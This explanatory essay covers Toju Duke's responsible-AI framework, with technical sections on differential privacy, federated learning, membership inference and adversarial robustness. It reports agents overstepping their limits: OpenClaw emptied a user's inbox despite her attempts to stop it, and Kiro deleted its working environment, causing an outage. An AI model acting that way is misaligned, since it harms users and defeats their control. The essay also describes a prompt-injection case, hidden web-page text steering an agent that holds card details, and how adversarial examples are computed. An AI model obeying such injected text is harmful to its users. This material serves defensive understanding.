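# Toju Duke on Privacy and Robustness in Responsible AI

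## Duke's framework and the case for privacy and robustness

Responsible AI is the practical side of AI ethics, the steps that keep an AI system from harming people. Toju Duke, a London-based author and adviser who used to manage responsible AI programmes at Google, divides that work into ten parts. One is privacy, the protection of the people whose data a system collects, learns from or handles. Another is robustness, how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change, by accident or by attack. Duke set out the ten parts in a 2023 book and has since discussed them in lectures, interviews and a second book.

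SpeakerHub's *Toju Duke*, a profile in a directory of conference speakers, lists a first degree in sociology and political science from Bayero University in Nigeria, a master's in design, marketing and communication, and a later master's in AI. In Future Medicine's *Responsible AI an interview with Toju Duke* (2023), Duke describes ten years at Google, first as a specialist on advertising products, then as product lead for Google Travel in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and for the last two years as a programme manager in Google Research. The agency profile Speakers Associates' *Toju Duke* gives her three years there. The figures may differ because she moved gradually. In about 2021 she told Silicon Republic that the move began with a fifth of her working time and grew into a full-time, six-month assignment.

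One of the projects was LaMDA, a language model that Google built for conversation. In *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms*, an interview with The Record that appears to date from early 2024, Duke recalls working with the team to run benchmarks, or standard tests, on the model before release. Some counted how often it mentioned women, men and non-binary people, or checked whether it called a nurse "he" or "her". Google's researchers explained in *LaMDA* (2022) that such bias is hard to catch because it can exist even when no single reply breaks a safety rule. For example, a model might rarely refer to women as CEOs in conversations about management. Counting tests help because this pattern shows only across many replies.

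Duke had left Google by August 2023. She runs Bedrock AI, a product and advisory company, and Diverse AI, a membership organisation that promotes diversity in AI and builds image datasets of communities that existing collections leave out. Her second book, *Responsible AI in Practice* (2025), written with the statistician Paolo Giudici, presents a risk assessment framework called SAFE-HAI.

### Models, training and deployment

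A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning model is a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples, called training data. O'Reilly's *AI Ethics, Fairness, and Privacy* points out that a developer can step through source code to see how it works, but training produces a file of learned parameters that is hard to interpret. The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters.

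Training sets a model's parameters by reducing the loss, a measure of the model's error. For example, a model with one parameter, *w*, might make a prediction by multiplying its input *x* by *w*. If *w* starts at 1 and the right answer *y* for *x* = 2 is 6, the model predicts 2. If the loss is the squared difference, it is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, which here is 2(*wx* − *y*)*x* = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. Because the gradient is negative, raising *w* lowers the loss, so training raises *w* by a small step. With a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 1 to 2.6, the prediction rises to 5.2, and the loss falls to 0.64.

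Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters using a gradient, which has one entry for each parameter and is usually averaged over a small batch of examples. Every example therefore slightly changes the parameters, including records about people, and traces of those records can stay in the model after a company deletes the originals.

Deployment is when the model goes into real use. Its parameters then usually stay fixed, but its inputs vary. They come from people and places the developers do not control, and some of those people may be hostile.

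### The ten parts

Duke's *Building Responsible AI Algorithms* (Apress, 2023) is a 190-page book with ten chapters in three parts. The list Duke gave Future Medicine that same month follows the same order and briefly describes what each part involves.

| Part of the book | Chapter | What Duke asks for, in the Future Medicine interview |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 1. Responsibility | A sense of responsibility, and reviews of failures that do not hunt for a culprit |
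| Foundation | 2. AI Principles | A decision on which applications to work on and which to avoid |
| Foundation | 3. Data | Accurate, good-quality data, with attention to copyright and other law |
| Implementation | 4. Fairness | Tests of the model against fairness metrics |
| Implementation | 5. Safety | Benchmarks and adversarial tests that bring out unsafe outputs |
| Implementation | 6. Humans in the Loop | Diverse annotators, and human feedback during training |
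| Implementation | 7. Explainability | Documentation and registration of datasets and models |
| Implementation | 8. Privacy | Privacy-preserving methods such as differential privacy |
| Implementation | 9. Robustness | Transfer learning and adversarial training, to protect models from bad actors |
| Ethical Considerations | 10. Ethics of AI and ML | Attention to energy use and to the pay and mental health of data workers |

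The order matters for privacy because an organisation that follows it decides which systems it will not build, and how it obtains data, before it reaches the technical methods of chapter 8.

The bookseller Book Curl's listing of *Building Responsible AI Algorithms* instead combines the two topics in chapter 9, "Privacy and Robustness". It still has ten chapters because it includes an extra one on the framework itself. Chapter 9 of the published text is "Robustness" alone, so the listing probably reflects an earlier plan. A 2023 lecture also paired the topics, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI can improve lives, but only if it's built responsibly*, which lists "privacy and robustness" together in its summary of the framework.

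### Why privacy and robustness are core

Duke's argument for privacy starts with the source of the data. She told Future Medicine in 2023 that large models depend on material from all over the internet, so developers have to protect the people in it. In European Business Magazine's *Championing Responsible AI*, she asks how companies harvest data, whether they infringe human rights in doing so, and whether they buy it from third parties with no ethical checks. That interview went online later, but she refers to ChatGPT as having launched "last year", which dates her answers to 2023. Someone who posted a holiday photograph ten years ago did not knowingly offer it for training and may never use the resulting product, but on this view developers owe that person privacy, as they do their customers.

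Independent support came in May 2026 from Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026). Amnesty studied the models behind popular tools, including GPT-3, Gemini, Llama and Midjourney, and concluded that such systems draw on billions of online posts and images, often without the explicit consent of the people who made them or appear in them. Amnesty goes much further than Duke. It calls the systems unlawful by design and wants states to ban those that rely on mass scraping (the automated copying of data from websites), while Duke recommends protective methods for systems that companies will keep building.

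The law is less settled than Amnesty's wording suggests. In an interview on a University of Oxford law faculty blog (2026), Mak says that collections such as Common Crawl and LAION-5B hold the personal data of billions of people. Mak treats it as an open question whether those people consented, and sees further questions about developers' "legitimate interest" in using the data even if they did. Duke's argument does not depend on how these questions are resolved, because it assumes only that people did not knowingly hand over the data, which is hard to dispute for most of what is on the web.

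A dataset built for a good purpose can still raise questions about consent. In AI Made Simple's *Toju Duke on Why Responsible AI Is a Business Strategy*, a podcast that seems, from its references, to date from early 2026, Duke recalls that IBM had to shut down Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make facial recognition fairer, because IBM had scraped the pictures from the internet. Duke's own plan, to pay photographers to record weddings, funerals and daily life in remote communities and make the images available to everyone, raises the same questions. Duke explains how the photographers would be involved, but not how the people in the pictures would give consent.

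Duke treats robustness as protection for the same people. In *Robustness*, the ninth chapter, Duke (2023) says that AI technologies must respect people's privacy and rights but also need protection from cyberattacks, which robust models help provide. Duke then describes robustness as the stability of an algorithm's performance. In the European Business Magazine interview, Duke describes it as security against bad actors who might hack a system to leak its data.

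These two descriptions cover different problems. A diagnostic model can start to fail without being attacked, because a hospital's new scanner produces slightly different images. An attacker can also copy personal data out of a system without affecting its performance. Privacy and robustness overlap when an attack on the model exposes someone's data, which has become more common with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. On the podcast, Duke gives the example of prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, perhaps as white text on a white background, and an agent with access to the user's address and credit card details treats it as a command.

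Outside that overlap, privacy and robustness can fail independently. In Martechvibe's *Giving Agents 100% Autonomy Will Only Lead to Failure*, a 2026 interview, Duke describes a company with no AI policy whose employees were uploading confidential customer information to ChatGPT. There was no attack, and a more secure model would not have helped. Duke also recounts how an agent, OpenClaw, emptied a Meta researcher's inbox and continued despite her attempts to stop it, and how Amazon's agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage by deciding to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Neither incident involved a leak of personal data. The textbook chapter *Responsible AI* makes the general point that a system can be algorithmically sound and still perpetuate injustice. These independent failures are a good reason to keep the two chapters separate, as the published book does, because a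 team needs to check both whether it should hold the data and whether the model works.

### Can a company recall AI?

Duke argues for putting safeguards in place before launch because a company cannot recall AI. On the podcast she contrasts it with retail goods, which a shop can take off the shelf. With AI, she says, "you cannot reduce the damage once it's done." She says this was one of the worries that led her into responsible AI. She adds that a manufacturer cannot sell a laptop until it passes set standards, and that AI has no equivalent requirement.

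The claim is too strong if taken literally, and Duke's own examples count against it. Amazon shut down a recruitment tool that favoured men's CVs. Google removed the label "gorilla" from its Photos app after the app applied it to Black people. MIT withdrew Tiny Images, an image dataset with racist and sexist labels, and Duke told Silicon Republic and The Record that it was "recalled". In 2023 she told Verdict that Google and Microsoft had pulled back facial recognition software that misidentified people with darker skin.

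Yet these withdrawals were partial or late. Verdict notes that Google stopped selling facial recognition through its cloud service but kept using it in its own products, and that Microsoft kept a face analysis tool in an app for people with visual impairments. Scholars had used and cited Tiny Images for years before MIT took it down. Whether a company can withdraw a model also depends on how it was released. A company can switch off a service it runs on its own computers within hours, but once it publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back.

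The argument is strongest for privacy, because nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked medical record. Removing personal data from a trained model is also hard. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Raconteur that companies would have to delete the model and retrain it without that data, and that they are not going to do so. Retraining is technically possible, so her point is about cost and willingness. The argument is weaker for robustness, because a developer can often patch a flaw or restrict a feature after launch, though this doesn't undo what an attacker has already done.

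Testing before launch is not enough either. Google had people try to provoke LaMDA into unsafe replies, and the researchers reported that most participants found common problems but not rare ones. They recommended testing continuously, at scale and with more varied participants. Duke also asks for ongoing monitoring in the Martechvibe interview, so the recall argument is better read as a reason to test before launch and keep monitoring afterwards.

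### Why companies neglect safeguards

Duke's explanation for missing safeguards has changed. In about 2021, while working at Google, she told Silicon Republic that the company supported "thoughtful regulation" and had its own AI principles. In 2023 she told Verdict that companies lagged behind researchers in understanding responsible AI. In the Record interview, she first pointed to the people who build the systems, who she said are mostly white men who overlook people unlike themselves without meaning harm. Her second explanation was cost.

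By early 2026, Duke saw companies putting profit first. On the podcast she describes a race in which they launch quickly and learn of the harm perhaps a year later. The harm often falls on a minority of users, repairing it takes money, staff and research, and no law compels the company to act. She says the EU's AI Act applies only in part and keeps changing. She recalls that Google turned down a project similar to her current image dataset because it would have cost over $1 million.

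Most of this evidence concerns bias, and some of it is impressionistic. Duke has repeatedly said the bias problem has improved by no more than 5%, but when she gave the figure to The Record, she added that the change was "not measurable".

The best reply to Duke's charge that companies put profit first is her own concession on the podcast that researchers are "still not quite sure how to fix the bias problem", especially in generative AI. She cites Google's attempt to correct for bias in Gemini, which led it to depict a pope as a Black man. If nobody knows how to fix bias, companies' failure to fix it does not prove that they put profit first. Duke also tells businesses that poor safeguards bring fines, lost customers and a damaged reputation. If that is right, the profit motive should favour safeguards, but only where the injured party can punish the company. A bank's customers can move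 their accounts, but a person whose photograph is in a scraped dataset has no such option.

Duke's explanation holds up fairly well for privacy, because asking for consent or collecting less data needs no scientific breakthrough. Robustness is neglected more because people don't know how to achieve it. The LaMDA researchers wrote in 2022 that effective adversarial testing of large language models was still an open problem, and a regulator can only make a company run tests that already exist.

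## Protecting personal data: governance, differential privacy and federated learning

Data governance is the set of rules an organisation follows to obtain, document, secure, use and delete data. Duke's advice on privacy begins with governance, asking how companies harvest data and whom they buy it from. In the European Business Magazine interview, she also wants them to store it securely.

A company does best to settle these questions before it trains a model. If it buys a dataset, it usually can't tell from the files alone whether the people in it consented, so it has to ask the seller. If it doesn't record where it copies a person's data, it can't reliably delete that data later.

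Governance also covers what staff do with data the company holds legitimately. Duke says the employees in her Martechvibe example, who uploaded customer information to ChatGPT, broke privacy law. Their firm had no AI policy. She recommends one with clear directives on testing, human review and "privacy techniques", which she does not name, along with training for the whole company.

The problem is common. Fortune (2025) reports that Varonis, a data security company, found employees using unapproved AI applications at nearly all the companies it studied. Varonis has a commercial interest in that finding, but a later survey supports it. Hollingworth (2026), in *Aussie workers are increasingly exposing customer data to public AI*, reports that 70% of Australian office workers regularly use AI tools despite company policies restricting them, and that 53% had faced some form of censure. Because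 those workers ignored existing policies, Duke's call for training is at least as important as her call for a policy, and a firm probably also needs to offer an approved tool that does the same job.

### How a trained model leaks

Even a company that obtains and guards its data properly can expose it by releasing a model trained on it. Models sometimes memorise training data, which means that their parameters hold details specific to one example and not just general patterns. In the clearest case, the model reproduces a passage of its training text word for word.

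In membership inference, a subtler attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. A model usually has a lower loss on examples it trained on, so an unusually low loss is a clue that the record was included. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, anyone who confirms that a neighbour's record was in the data learns that the neighbour has HIV.

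Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tested an attack that infers whether a text was used to fine-tune a model, that is, to train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with the original, looking only at the words the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly. If the text was in the training data, fine-tuning tends to have raised the probability of the right word, even where the model still ranks another word higher. The attack divides the total of the upward shifts in probability by the total of the downward ones, and a high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data. On GPT-2, an older language model that the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack identified 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the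 others. The best earlier method identified 17.5%.

Half of the texts in that test came from the training data, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the data, an attacker with the same rates would flag about 66 people correctly and 99 wrongly. The attacker also needs the original model, or one like it, and the probabilities the fine-tuned model assigns to each word, which many chatbots do not reveal.

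How a company trains a model greatly affects how well these attacks work. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, detection fell from 82.6% to 1.5%. Models that have only had their initial training, on huge datasets, are also harder to attack. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known attacks. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random outside one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under typical training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7. It rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

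Medical records pose a further difficulty because a good model should infer diagnoses. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) gave a model partial hospital records and checked its continuations for sensitive diagnoses. One record included a very low count of CD8 immune cells, and the model predicted HIV, which is a sound clinical inference. Another described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, yet the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. That prediction could be memorized from a real patient's record or could be a bad guess.

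Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, separated the two by attaching a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training. Nothing in medicine predicts a random label, so a model can recover it only by memorising. With 228,508 patients, the model did barely better than chance (AUC 0.549). With 1,000 patients and deliberate overtraining, recovery was essentially perfect. A small hospital that trains its own model on a few patients therefore faces a greater risk of memorisation than a large consortium, provided the consortium doesn't overtrain.

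### What differential privacy guarantees

These tests cover known attacks, and someone may invent a better one. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker can learn. It is the one privacy method Duke recommends by name, telling Future Medicine that it protects an individual's data within a dataset.

The definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised computation *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes *S*,

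Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, any output is almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. The privacy budget ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both were zero, nobody's data would affect the output, so it would be useless.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, illustrates the definition. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have used an illegal drug. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from a user as from a non-user, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1, with δ = 0. Someone who thought it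 50% likely that a neighbour had used the drug could be at most 75% sure after seeing the neighbour's answer.

The researcher can still estimate the overall rate of drug use. If the true rate is 10%, the share who say "yes" is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30. The researcher subtracts 0.25, because a quarter would say "yes" even if nobody used the drug, then divides by 0.5, because each extra user adds only half a "yes" on average. This gives (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.10.

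Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 respondents, the typical error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if everyone simply told the truth. With 100,000 it falls to 0.3, which is why differential privacy suits organisations with a lot of data. The protection also weakens when the question is repeated. If the researcher asks the same people again and they flip new coins, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from a user as from a non-user, and ε has doubled. The term "budget" is used because each release of information uses up some of the privacy loss allowed.

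### Training a private model

Developers can apply the same idea to the training loop. In each round, the computer

1. draws a random batch of examples and works out a separate gradient for each one;
2. clips the gradients, scaling down any that are longer than a fixed limit;
3. adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise in proportion to the limit;
4. divides by the batch size and adjusts the parameters as usual;
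5. adds the round's privacy cost to a running total, so that training can stop before it exceeds the budget.

Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch of three examples has gradients of −16, 0.5 and −0.4. Without clipping, they add up to −15.9, nearly all of it from the first example. With a clipping limit of 1, the first gradient becomes −1 and the sum is −0.9. If the random noise added is 0.3, the sum becomes −0.6 and the average −0.2. An observer who sees that result can't tell whether the unusual example was in the batch, because noise could have produced the same difference.

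The largest public test of this method at the time came from Google. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used it to train a language model with a billion parameters from the start, and released the model for anyone to download. They used batches of about 518,000 text sequences, because a large batch dilutes the noise, and trained for 100,000 rounds on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. The model has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. An ε of 2 limits the change in probability to a factor of about 7.4, so a suspicion of 50% could rise to at most 88%.

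To check for memorisation, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages and compared its next 50 with the originals. They found no matches, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. The drawback of this protection is lower benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
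|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues rate the model as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer training recipe may explain some of the gap between the two models, but the method would be expected to weaken performance on general knowledge. Clipping and noise suppress whatever appears in only a few examples, including private facts, rare facts and patterns specific to small groups.

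The model fills the gaps with false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against the real article. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. In a separate experiment, they tried to teach GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13 or below, it failed to learn even the facts it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. This is a serious drawback for a hospital, because a model that invents facts about a rare disease could harm patients.

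Applying the method only to fine-tuning reduces accuracy less. On the science articles, accuracy fell from 56.1% without privacy to 53.6% with ε = 16. But an ε of 16 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of nearly nine million, so it guarantees almost nothing, even if the noise protects more in practice. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect people in the original training data, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

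VaultGemma's guarantee also has a gap, because it covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than one person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For seven copies, the simplest bound on ε is 7 × 2 = 14. Someone who appears in hundreds of web pages has much weaker protection than the headline ε of 2 implies. A company that follows Duke's recommendation therefore has to choose both a value of ε and what counts as one unit of data. Duke specifies neither in the Future Medicine interview.

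### Federated learning

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals, but someone still has to gather the data. Federated learning avoids this by training a shared model from updates that each device or institution computes on its own data. Google introduced it in 2017 and has used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on its Gboard phone keyboard (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022, *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*). Duke does not mention federated learning in the interviews with Future Medicine, European Business Magazine or Martechvibe, although it suits the hospitals and banks that her advice addresses.

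The basic method is federated averaging. A server sends the current model to each participant, which trains it for a while on local data and returns the change in the parameters. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to participants with more data. Suppose one hospital has 100 records and its training raises a parameter by 0.8, while another has 300 records and its training raises the same parameter by 0.4. The weighted average is (100 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4)/400 = 0.5, so the server raises the parameter by 0.5 and starts another round.

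No patient record leaves either hospital, but a model update can still reveal one. In logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the inputs. An update might come from a single patient whose inputs are a constant 1, an age of 70, and a 1 for diabetes. If the model predicts 0.8 and the right answer is 1, the error is −0.2 and the gradient is (−0.2, −14, −0.2). Dividing the gradient by its first number recovers the patient's exact data, (1, 70, 1). Larger batches and more complex models make the data harder to recover, but they don't guarantee that it stays private.

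Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Suppose the two hospitals' weighted updates are 80 and 120, and they secretly agree on a random number, 37. The first adds it and sends 117, and the second subtracts it and sends 83. The server receives two numbers that are meaningless on their own but still add up to 200. But the first hospital knows its own update is 80, so once it sees the average it can work out that the other's is 120. With thousands of participants, one participant can't work out another's update this way, but the finished model can still memorise training data. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, point out that basic federated systems do not require anonymisation and offer limited protection against a malicious server.

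Federated learning therefore also needs added noise, which can come from a trusted party or from each participant. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, consider hospitals that trust neither the server nor each other. Each hospital must make its messages differentially private for every patient before sending them. This approach requires little trust, but it adds a lot of noise. If 10,000 phones each add their own noise, the average is 100 times noisier than if one trusted party adds the same amount once to the total.

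In October 2026 Google announced a system that tries to supply that trusted party in hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes phones that send their raw training data, encrypted, to Google's servers instead of sending updates. Only a trusted execution environment can decrypt the data. This is a sealed part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. Before uploading, each phone checks a public log that lists the exact programs allowed to use the data. Outsiders can read those programs and confirm that they add the noise Google promises, which they could not do with the old system's server code.

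Because the system has all the uploads, it can also space out each phone's contributions. In 5,000 rounds of training an English keyboard model, no phone took part more than three times, compared with eight under the old system. For the same privacy budget, the old schedule would have needed nearly twice as much noise. In a live trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed held steady and training took three weeks instead of two months.

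Daly and colleagues report a privacy budget three times smaller, but they measure it in zCDP, a different unit from ε. The standard conversion is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), where ρ is the zCDP value. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, reducing ρ from 0.641 to 0.215 lowers ε from about 8.3 to 4.7, which is a real gain but closer to a halving than a threefold cut.

This is hardly federated learning by the usual definition, since the raw data leaves the phone. Google has redefined the term around people's control over their data. That replaces an easily understood promise, that the data stays on the phone, with one that depends on processors having no exploitable flaws, and the researchers acknowledge that current processors have known weaknesses. The better noise schedule and the public code make this a reasonable trade-off for a keyboard. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth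 of VaultGemma's size. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a separate project that combines secure aggregation with trusted hardware.

### Consent, copyright and chatbots

None of this gives a company permission to use the data. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about the person in a scraped holiday photograph, but that person never agreed to the photograph's use. Even in Google's new system, phone owners who object have to opt out.

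Copyright is a separate issue, which Duke lists under data rather than privacy. If a model can't reproduce its training text, authors have one less ground for complaint, but the developer has still copied their work to train it. Adding noise to the gradients does not settle whether that copying was lawful.

Neither differential privacy nor federated learning would have kept the customer information in Duke's ChatGPT example from the provider, because employees typed it into the chatbot. A chatbot has to process the whole prompt to answer it, so the provider receives the data however privately the developer trained the model. The same is true of the card details a user gives an AI agent. Differential privacy could help only if the provider later trained on the conversation. The employer can prevent the disclosure by removing customer details before the text leaves its systems, or by giving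 staff a model that runs on those systems.

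## Keeping models reliable under attack and under change

A model can keep its training data private and still give wrong answers. In writing, Duke defines robustness as stable performance, which covers any cause of failure, but in interviews she mostly uses the word to mean protection against attackers. In comments to Future Medicine, she recommended adversarial training and transfer learning as defenses against attacks.

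Every model's performance varies a little, so Duke's definition needs a minimum acceptable level. *Machine Learning Robustness* (2024), an introductory chapter, calls a deployed model robust if a specified range of changes to its inputs does not push its performance below a permitted level. That level depends on the use, since a tool that supports clinical decisions has much less room for error than a spam filter. A company that wants to apply Duke's definition therefore has to write down which changes it expects and how much accuracy loss it will accept.

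### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. A slight change can be enough because small changes to many features can add up. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model scores scans using 1,000 features, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a score above zero means "tumour". An attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but together they lower it by 0.5. A scan that scored 0.3 now scores −0.2, and the model misses the tumour.

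Random noise of the same size does far less damage because most of the changes cancel out. If each feature moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the score typically shifts by 0.0005 × √1,000, or about 0.016. A model can therefore pass a test on noisy inputs and still fail against an attacker. Image models are especially vulnerable because images have so many features. Even the small colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, contain 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers each.

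Neural networks often behave almost linearly over small changes to their input. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attacker who has the model can instead calculate the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether to raise or lower each input value to increase the loss. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo point out that adversarial examples exist for any classifier that doesn't give the same answer to every input, so their existence is less surprising than how common they are.

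### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training adds such inputs to the training loop. Ordinary training looks for the parameters *w* that give the lowest average loss *L*. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average *worst* loss:

min over *w* of the average, over all examples (*x*, *y*), of [ max *L*(*w*; *x′*, *y*) over all *x′* within *r* of *x* ].

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is the correct answer and *x′* is an altered input. The perturbation limit *r* is the most any one feature may change. The inner step finds the most damaging change within that limit, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to counter it.

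In the linear example, the worst shift is *r* times the total size of the weights, 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A model that used only ten features, each with a weight of 0.1, would have a total of 1 and a worst shift of 0.05. But it wouldn't use the other 990 features, and if they held weak but real clues, it would make more mistakes on ordinary scans. This is one reason robustness tends to reduce accuracy.

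No simple formula gives the worst input for a neural network, so the computer searches for it. It takes several small gradient steps and moves the input back within *r* whenever a step goes too far. With ten steps, each round of training needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks that can shift each colour value by up to 8 levels on a scale of 255. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes without an attack. The average robust model does much worse, especially on tests with more categories.

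| Test set | Perturbation limit | Robust models, unaltered images | Robust models, attacked images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% |

The last column overstates the accuracy lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. When Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or similar design, the average gap shrank from 12.0 percentage points to 7.6. Whether robustness is worth that loss depends on who might attack the model. People try to fool spam filters every day, but few have a reason to fool a model that predicts crop yields.

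Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kind of change it was trained on. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change thousands of colour values by far more than 8 levels, though a person would still recognise the picture. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier findings that rotating or moving a picture can cause leading models to misclassify it. In one experiment, changes to hue and saturation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below the 10% expected from random guessing.

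Duke told Future Medicine that adversarial training resists attacks "designed to corrupt the data in the model". That description sounds more like poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Standard adversarial training isn't designed to stop poisoning, because it assumes that the training data is sound and that the attacker alters inputs later. It also doesn't stop a hacker from copying a database, which is the data leak Duke mentions in European Business Magazine.

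Adversarial training may make other companies' models easier to attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained models fool other models more effectively than those made with ordinary ones. The effect was strongest when the target was adversarially trained too. This is probably because adversarially trained models learn more meaningful features, which different models share. A developer that publishes a robust model could therefore protect its own users while giving attackers a better tool against other developers' models.

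### Distribution shift

Models also fail without an attacker. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* lists real-world data that differs from what developers assumed in training as a separate threat from attacks and hardware faults. This difference is called distribution shift, and it has three main forms:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the right answer for a given input does not. A hospital buys a new scanner, and its images are slightly darker.
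- Label shift: some answers become more or less common. A hospital uses a model developed on very ill patients to screen the general public.
- Concept shift: the same input comes to call for a different answer. A phrase that once marked an email as spam becomes normal in business.

A company that monitors only a model's overall accuracy can easily miss label shift. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients are ill, 90% of the people it flags are ill. If a clinic uses it to screen 1,000 people of whom 10 are ill, it flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so only about 8% of those flagged are ill. The model's overall accuracy is 90% in both cases.

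Several of Duke's examples fit this description, although she presents them as problems of bias or data. In the Martechvibe interview, she describes an algorithm that advertises expensive trainers to a 20-year-old white man in a wealthy neighbourhood but never to a 20-year-old African American woman, because old data marks her neighbourhood as poor when it is now middle and upper class. This is concept shift, since her address is the same but no longer suggests that she can't afford the shoes. Newer data would correct that mistake, but the system might still be unfair because it could exclude people whose neighbourhoods really are poor.

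Duke's medical example is less clearly a case of distribution shift. She told Future Medicine that a patient's readings may change over time, and that a model that doesn't account for this may lead to a severe condition being diagnosed as mild. This variation is a shift only if the training data lacks it, as when developers train a model on readings taken before breakfast and clinics use it on readings taken at any hour.

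A face recognition system may be used on people who differ from those in its training data. Duke told AI Made Simple that when her team downloaded part of an open image dataset, the images were mostly of white men. Suppose a system makes mistakes on 1% of faces from a group that supplies 95% of both the training and test images, and on 20% of faces from everyone else. Its overall error rate is 1.95% in testing, but 10.5% in a city where the two groups are the same size. The change in population explains the higher average, but the error rate for the second group was already 20%, which the developer could have found before launch by testing each group separately.

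O'Reilly's *Robustness*, a chapter from a different machine-learning book, treats fairness as robustness to demographic variation. For example, a language model trained mostly on one group's speech may do badly on another's.

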